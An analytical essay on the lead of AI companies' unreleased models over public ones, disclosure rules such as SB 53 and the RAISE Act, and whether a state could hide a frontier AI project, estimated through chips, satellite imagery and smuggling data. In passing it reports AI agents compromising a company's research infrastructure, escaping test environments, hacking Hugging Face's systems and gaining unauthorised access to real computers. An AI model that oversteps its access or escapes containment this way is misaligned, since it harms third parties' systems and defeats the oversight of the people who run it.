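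Safety concerns lengthened the intervals before release again in the summer of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company discovered on 20 July that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and moved work on the model into more secure systems. On 1 September OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra, but that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A released model can therefore be weaker than the version its developer uses.

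Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which it has no plans to release, in a risk report in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff were using it heavily for coding and generating data, and found it noticeably better than Claude Mythos 5 at many tasks. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to sell. It also admitted that it was less sure than before of how capable its models were, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Outsiders have little hope of measuring Anthropic's lead over the public models if Anthropic itself cannot.

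Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the earlier interval of six weeks amounts to a lead of 1.6 points, which is too small for the index to detect reliably. The seven-month interval amounts to about eight points, which is a clear improvement.

### What employees describe

The gap may now be much larger. On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said the companies had struggled in internal tests to control unreleased models that were "far more powerful" than the public ones. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

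An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to improve security. In the responses Mills quotes, neither company disputed that the stronger models exist.

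Her sources were anonymous and gave no test scores, so it is hard to convert "far more powerful" into a lead in months. People who use the models every day are well placed to judge them, but the most alarmed are also the most likely to talk to a reporter. Anthropic's August report was more restrained, describing the step from Claude Mythos 5 to Model 2 as smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Either the companies' internal models improved a great deal between August and November, or the two accounts measure different things.

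Published mathematics supports the first explanation. In August an unreleased research version of Claude found a new lower bound connected with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. According to Anthropic, an employee who is not a mathematician had asked it to prove the hypothesis. The model tried 650 ideas without success. On a second attempt it spent a day and a half running about 60 copies of itself, which checked one another's work. In November a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version to prove the full hypothesis.

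A published proof establishes only a minimum for what a hidden model can do. It does not show that public models would have failed. Outsiders could give them the same problem, but a fair test requires a model that cannot look up the answer. A company that publishes its successes may not disclose the hundreds of problems on which its model made no progress.

### One hypothesis, two refutations

The best evidence on how OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal models compare comes from a problem that both companies solved in October 2026. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the worst-case time to decide whether a logical formula with n true-or-false variables can be satisfied grows exponentially with n, so doubling n roughly squares the time. Each company proved this false by giving a method whose running time grows more slowly. Neither method has any practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's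 claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any formula small enough to fit into a computer.

Anthropic's paper, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, without human input, while writing 14 million tokens. At an assumed price of $50 per million tokens, that would cost $700. Unless Anthropic left earlier failed runs out of the count, the result required an unusual model more than a large budget.

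OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and the manuscript is dated 25 October. Самойлова (2026) notes in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* that OpenAI's model was also unreleased. Anthropic posted its paper at 05:12 UTC on 27 October, when it was still the evening of 26 October in California.

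Anthropic and Самойлова both describe the two results as independent and concurrent. Anthropic dates its discovery to ten days before OpenAI's announcement. If that is correct, the announcement cannot have prompted the discovery, but outsiders cannot check the date. OpenAI had also shown its result to a group of specialists, including two who had formulated the hypothesis, so some people outside OpenAI may have known of it before the public did. Independent discovery is still the more plausible explanation, because Anthropic's paper came with a computer-checkable proof and both models could draw on the same decades of published research.

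OpenAI has not said what day its model found the refutation. It had released solutions to 372 other problems by 7 October, but not this one. If the model found the refutation between then and 25 October, the two discoveries were at most nine days apart. If OpenAI already had it in early October and was still checking it, OpenAI was first, perhaps by several weeks.

If one company had instead been a year ahead, and could have found the refutation at any time in that year, the chance that it would do so only in the last nine days would be about one in forty. The near-tie is good evidence against a year's gap in this kind of work. It would be weaker evidence if both companies had only just begun to try their models on famous conjectures, since the leader would not have been looking for the refutation earlier. The models also solved hundreds of problems that autumn, and a coincidence on one of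 them attracts more attention than the many they solved separately. OpenAI does not seem to have matched Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis by early December.

A gap of weeks or a few months best fits all of this evidence. Because rivals have unreleased models too, a company's lead over the public can be much larger than its lead over a rival. If one company's internal model is eight months ahead of anything on sale and a rival's is seven months ahead, the first company leads the public by eight months but the rival by only one.

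The refutation itself soon stopped being special. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler one within about a month.

### How the secrets get out

The public usually learns that a strong internal model exists before learning the methods behind it. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned their board about a discovery called Q*. The public learned little more until OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, almost ten months later.

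Employees are one source of such news. California does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so a researcher can leave one company and start work at its rival the following week. Trade secret law forbids researchers from taking files, but they still remember which approach worked. Departing staff reveal much less technical detail in public. For example, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Fortune (2026).

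Outside testers see more, but not always the newest models. In November, METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published an update on their ability to carry out AI research. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was based on public models. Testers who get access before a release generally have to accept limits on what they publish, and they may tell a government what they found months before they can tell anyone else.

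Accidents have revealed information about unreleased models. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had gained access to real computers without permission. Meta reported similar behaviour in its own tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). If an unreleased model breaks into somebody else's network, the victim may find out. EconoTimes reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 escapes from testing environments. A court could order the company to hand over internal records.

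Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and OpenAI has been preparing to do the same. A company that sells shares in the United States must disclose facts that would matter to a buyer, but it can describe unreleased technology in general terms. It also has a reason to tell buyers that its best work is still to come. When OpenAI told Axios that it was slowing the release of its Astra model (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026), it both warned the public about the model and advertised it.

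The wish for credit pushes companies to publish even sooner. Anthropic kept its refutation to itself for ten days, then published within hours of OpenAI's announcement. Joliot's group in Paris refused to keep quiet about fission in 1939 partly for the same reason. But an AI company can get credit for a result without revealing its commercially important secret. Anthropic's paper explains an algorithm for logical formulas, and nothing in the proof would help a rival train the model that found it.

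The methods are also becoming easier to guard. OpenAI set its security rules for Astra in response to the danger of hacking, but restricting where staff can run a model also makes the model harder to steal.

### What companies must disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places stricter duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Most of the public disclosures it requires depend on "deployment", which the law defines as making a model available to a third party. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before deploying a new model, but not for a model that only its employees use.

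Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework that covers how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of these risks, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The state keeps these summaries confidential. The public can therefore read how a company intends to handle a powerful internal model, but the company does not have to announce that it has one.

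Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. For example, the theft of an unreleased model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a company could lose its lead to spies without being legally required to report the theft.

SB 53 also protects certain employees who warn the authorities or their own managers of a serious danger. It does not protect people who talk to reporters, as Mills's sources did.

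New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's SB 53, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Both laws address catastrophic harm, not how far one company is ahead of another. Under either law, state officials may learn about an internal model long before the public does, while rivals may learn nothing.

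### Could months turn into years?

An unreleased model is also a research tool that competitors do not have. Suppose a company's best internal model lets it do AI research eight times as fast as before, and a rival gets an equally good one three months later. In those three months the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in two years.

But the rival then speeds up as well. With research eight times as fast, it covers the same ground in three months, so by the calendar it is still three months behind. In general, if a rival follows the same path L months later and both work m times as fast as before, then

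lead in calendar time = L

lead in months of earlier progress = m × L

The leader has at most three months to use an ability that nobody else has, but the gap between the two companies' models at any moment is as large as a two-year lead used to produce. That gap could be decisive in a field such as hacking, where three months is long enough to do a great deal.

The lead in calendar time grows only if something stops the rival from following the same path. The rival might have too few chips to run thousands of AI researchers, or it might have relied on distilling models that the leader no longer sells.

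So far, the available figures suggest a much smaller speed-up than eightfold. In its November 2026 update, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run models for users. OpenAI cautioned that the rise may partly reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over, not just better models.

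Progress may also speed up by less than the tasks that agents complete. If agents make half of the work ten times as fast and leave the rest unchanged, the whole job takes 55% as long, so it goes 1.8 times as fast. For research to go eight times as fast, no more than an eighth of the work could still take as long as before. People still chose which ideas to pursue, and OpenAI wrote in September that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' effort, and that a shortage of computing power may matter more as other obstacles disappear.

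OpenAI's survey of its own researchers gives another rough estimate. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep their coding agents. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. A three-month lead would then equal about five months of progress without agents, or less if computing power is the real limit. The answers are hypothetical and come from people who like using the agents. Even so, 1.7 is far below the factor of eight needed to turn a three-month lead into a two-year one.

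Even this overstates OpenAI's advantage, because its rivals have agents too. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. Companies without a frontier model of their own can buy access to one. The leader's advantage depends on how much better its private tools are than the best tools its rivals can use, and no published study has measured that difference.

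A six-month lead is already a larger gap in capability than it used to be. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, six months equals seven points. At the six points a year that Epoch measured for models without step-by-step reasoning, a seven-point gain would have taken 14 months. Epoch links the faster pace to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, so the speedup is not evidence that AI was already accelerating its own development.

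Use of the agents is growing quickly. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October, though part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models. If a company's research suddenly became several times faster, outsiders might not find out until its next release. OpenAI has proposed that all AI developers regularly publish measurements of how much AI speeds up their work, but it has not set a date for its own next update.

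## Could a state run a frontier AI project in secret?

A company eventually has to sell something, but a state could pay for a frontier AI project, keep the models to itself and deny that the project exists. It would still need an enormous number of chips, and the buildings and electricity to run them.

### Chips, power and people

Analysts measure AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre by this measure is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Its computers can draw 946 megawatts, nearly enough to power San Diego. At Epoch AI's assumed cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, the site would cost about $36 billion.

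Official cost estimates for such a project have quickly become outdated. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, said in May 2025 that a government programme to build AI as capable as humans would cost $10 billion to $30 billion over several years. Even $30 billion would now buy a smaller site than Colossus 2.

Developers rarely say how much compute a training run takes. Suppose a run needs 10²⁷ operations, almost 50 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, and the chips work at 40% of their top speed. Colossus 2 could finish it in 13 days. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, would need six months.

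The largest AI sites are also growing fast. In September 2024 the record was 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months. By contrast, designs for a codebreaking quantum computer have been getting smaller, and some might draw only a few megawatts. A secret AI project gets easier to hide only if its owner settles for the same level of capability. If better methods triple what each chip can achieve every year, a model that took 100,000 chips to train would need about 11,000 two years later. By then the best models would be more capable, so a small project could stay secret but would not be ahead.

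Staff are harder to count than chips. In China, most of the people with the tacit skill to train large models work for companies that release their models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. A secret project would have to recruit from these companies or work inside one of them.

### What satellite images show

Epoch AI looks for data centres in company announcements, news reports, local permit files and satellite images. Large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. The cooling units also show roughly how much power the computers use, since nearly all of it turns into heat. Epoch estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling at a Google site in Omaha from its seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, implies about 212 megawatts.

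Most estimates are rougher. Epoch expects about 80% of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once estimated the power of a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips and have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

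Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 American sites in November 2025, with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By 3 December 2026 the database covered 96 sites and an estimated 46% of capacity, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably ordinary commercial capacity in smaller or less publicised buildings. Still, Epoch, a private research group using commercial images and public documents, has not yet located about half of the world's AI chips.

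The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested what images add to official announcements. It followed the construction of a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. The developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken that month showed that even the foundations were unfinished. The steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The study also examined the first Colossus site in Memphis, where photographs from an aircraft had shown 35 gas turbines, although the permits covered only 15. A satellite image from October 2025 showed 12.

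According to the same study, satellites are much worse at finding a data centre that nobody has mentioned, because data centres look too much like other buildings. An image of Ajman from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows fenced construction yards and some storage units. An analyst who came across it at the time would have had little reason to think of AI. Ordinary images also can't show chips or what they are computing. Thermal images may help a little. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can pick out heat sources 3.5 metres across, which might show whether a finished building is running.

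These methods give only a rough estimate of the computing power at Huawei's Horinger data center in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. They could tell from satellite images that three buildings were working, because water vapour hung over a cooling tower and some of the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when a fan turns while the satellite is recording one colour after another. To convert power into a number of chips, they had to assume that Huawei had filled the buildings with the chips it was selling about four months earlier. The total could be as low as 36,000 or as high as 141,000, even though the site was public enough for construction to begin with an official ceremony.

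### Following the chips

Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, so analysts can also count chips as they leave the factory. Epoch AI's database of chip sales draws on financial reports and analysts' estimates. In January 2026, its world total was above 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

China's own chip production is small by comparison. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's output depends on a scarce kind of fast memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as it can get in China in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. To overtake the United States with a secret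 supply of its own chips, China would therefore also need secret memory factories.

Smuggled chips are a bigger gap in the accounts. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Indictments and press investigations had already documented nearly 300,000, so the lower figure is fairly solid, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

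Chip smuggling also leaves records. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company ownership files to trace likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips. Some of the buyers were universities. Researchers also found "fingerprints" of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Finding such fingerprints presumably requires a model to examine, which a secret project would not provide.

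### China's total

Chinese official figures imply less AI computing power than foreign analysts estimate. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites a Chinese industry conference's figure of 788 exaflops for June 2025. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second, and an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ on the 16-bit numbers this figure assumes, so 788 exaflops equals about 800,000 H100-equivalents. A forecast of 1,037 exaflops for the end of 2025 equals a little over a million, while Epoch's smuggling estimate implies about two million at that date.

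Officials may have left out smuggled chips, which their owners have reason not to report. But subtracting Epoch's median for smuggling still leaves 1.3 million, so this could be the whole explanation only if smuggling was well above the median. Epoch's total may also be too high.

Other published totals count different things. Strider and SCSP's *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) reports an official total of 246 exaflops in June 2024 for computing of every kind. It also gives a total of more than 750 exaflops for 184 AI data centres, including some that owners had only announced. Of the 207 centres on its full list, 106 were operating. Totals also depend on the number format used, since an H100 can do twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Public rankings of supercomputers help little because owners choose whether to enter their machines, and the best-known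 list tests 64-bit arithmetic, which AI hardly uses.

Estimates based on Epoch's data put China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 15% (Tao), or 11% when measured by electricity (Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*). Outsiders know much less about where that computing power is. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in Epoch's database were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Cottier and Bye searched widely and found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Together with Horinger, these sites would have perhaps 250,000 H100-equivalents, at most about an eighth of China's total.

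### "Behind the curtain"

Kuiken said at the same event in 2025 that China was doing better than Americans thought. "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," he said, and he thought Americans should always assume this. As with the Commission's similar statement about quantum computers, this is advice on how to plan, and he gave little evidence that China's best is in fact hidden.

His example was DeepSeek, whose progress had surprised Americans that January. But DeepSeek had published R1's main training method well before releasing the model, so Americans had underestimated a company working largely in the open.

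There is better evidence that the Chinese state wants AI for military purposes and is willing to get chips secretly. Strider and SCSP linked 856 organisations to the country's AI data centres and found that at least 88 had ties to the armed forces, the defence industry or organisations under American sanctions. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips held by Chinese companies and the Chinese military at $10 billion. None of this shows that the military has a better model than DeepSeek or Moonshot. Armed forces also use AI to analyse images and steer drones, which takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model.

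The main reason to doubt that a much better secret model exists is the number of chips it would need. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A secret Chinese project of that size would have taken most of the two million in China at the end of 2025, leaving very few for Chinese companies. Yet those companies kept releasing models about half a year behind the American ones.

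A smaller project could have escaped notice. Suppose it had 300,000 H100-equivalents, 15% of China's total. OpenAI would have almost six times as many. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the project would be nine or ten months behind. It could close some of that gap by copying published research, including the work of China's own companies, but it would need a large discovery of its own to take the lead.

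Kuiken is probably right in a narrow sense, since Chinese companies surely have unreleased models, as American ones do. But information still leaks from them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* analyses a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder discusses the company's computing resources and Huawei's systems in detail.

### How much could stay hidden under an agreement?

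The most detailed estimates of what a secret project could conceal come from people designing a treaty. *AI 2040*, by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the scenario, summarises the agreement. Both governments would control the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through the makers' customer records, and move them to data centres that the other side could inspect.

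The forecasters think this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that a government hiding the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to build AI that could improve itself fast enough to give a decisive advantage. According to a fuller version of the estimate, quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence if it began diverting chips a year before the agreement. That is an 80% range, so the forecasters allow about a one in ten chance that China could hide more.

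The size of such a project depends on when the agreement starts. For an agreement starting in January 2026, when 15 million H100-equivalents existed, the project would have between 15,000 and 210,000 H100-equivalents.

| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, all sites | 1.7 million |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Hidden project under an agreement in January 2026 | 15,000 to 210,000 |
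| Horinger | 81,000 |

The world total could be more than ten times larger by 2029, and the same percentages would then allow a hidden project larger than Colossus 2 is today. That project would still be tiny compared with the open ones, so the forecasters expect it to progress slowly.

The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China accepts inspectors, and neither is true now. Smuggling is also a problem for the estimate, because Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips was more than 4% of the world total, three times the upper end of the range. The two figures are compatible if most smuggled chips are in ordinary commercial data centres, where inspectors could find them. But tracing chips through customer records works badly when the recorded customer was a front. The forecasters say that their team members had different intuitions about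 secret projects and that they remain very uncertain.

Inspectors would have to look for hidden data centres and for hidden work in known ones. Detecting hidden work needs monitoring equipment inside the buildings. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, say that about 99% of relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that the equipment would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new one.

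A project is much less likely to stay secret for a decade than for a year. If a rival has a 20% chance of finding it each year, it has an 80% chance of staying secret for one year, 33% for five years and 11% for ten. Nobody has good data for the yearly figure, and the evidence from the early nuclear programmes is mixed. Soviet intelligence found the Allied bomb project early, but the CIA misjudged the date of the Soviet bomb by almost four years. A data centre also has many civilian uses, as Biopreparat's factories did, so a rival could know the building well and still misjudge what goes on inside.

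### What spies may already know

A rival government may discover a secret AI project long before the public does. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) concluded that existing data centres were not secure enough to protect a US national project to build superintelligence. They run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. According to Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, they learned of a case where attackers had stolen intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre. A former OpenAI researcher also told them about two weaknesses that could have let a foreign state steal OpenAI's models. Someone had reported one of them internally, but nobody fixed it for months.

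OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. Greg Allen, an outside expert at a Washington think tank, told Perrigo that criminal gangs had already broken into Nvidia and that China's intelligence services were far more capable. According to The Washington Times, Gladstone goes further, saying China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier developer. That claim rests on interviews with people inside the industry and the intelligence services, and the public version of the report omits many details, so outsiders can't check it. If it is even partly right, Beijing may know more than the American public about models such as Anthropic's unreleased Model 2.

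China's efforts to obtain chips and information stayed out of public view for years. *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia* (Ilie, November 2026) relays a New York Times report that the country's spy agency had been running a secret campaign to help Chinese companies get both, beginning several years before a spying scandal at Nvidia. Others allege that the head of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, is a Chinese spy. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that he had not believed she was one and that the US government had never given him an intelligence briefing about her. If the allegation is true, American intelligence either missed it or did not warn Nvidia.

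American agencies presumably know more about Chinese data centres than Epoch does, and they would have time to look. At Horinger, 20 months passed between the first land clearing and the first working building. A rival that spotted a much larger site early could have more than a year's notice before anyone trained a model there, although it might need a spy to learn how good the model was.
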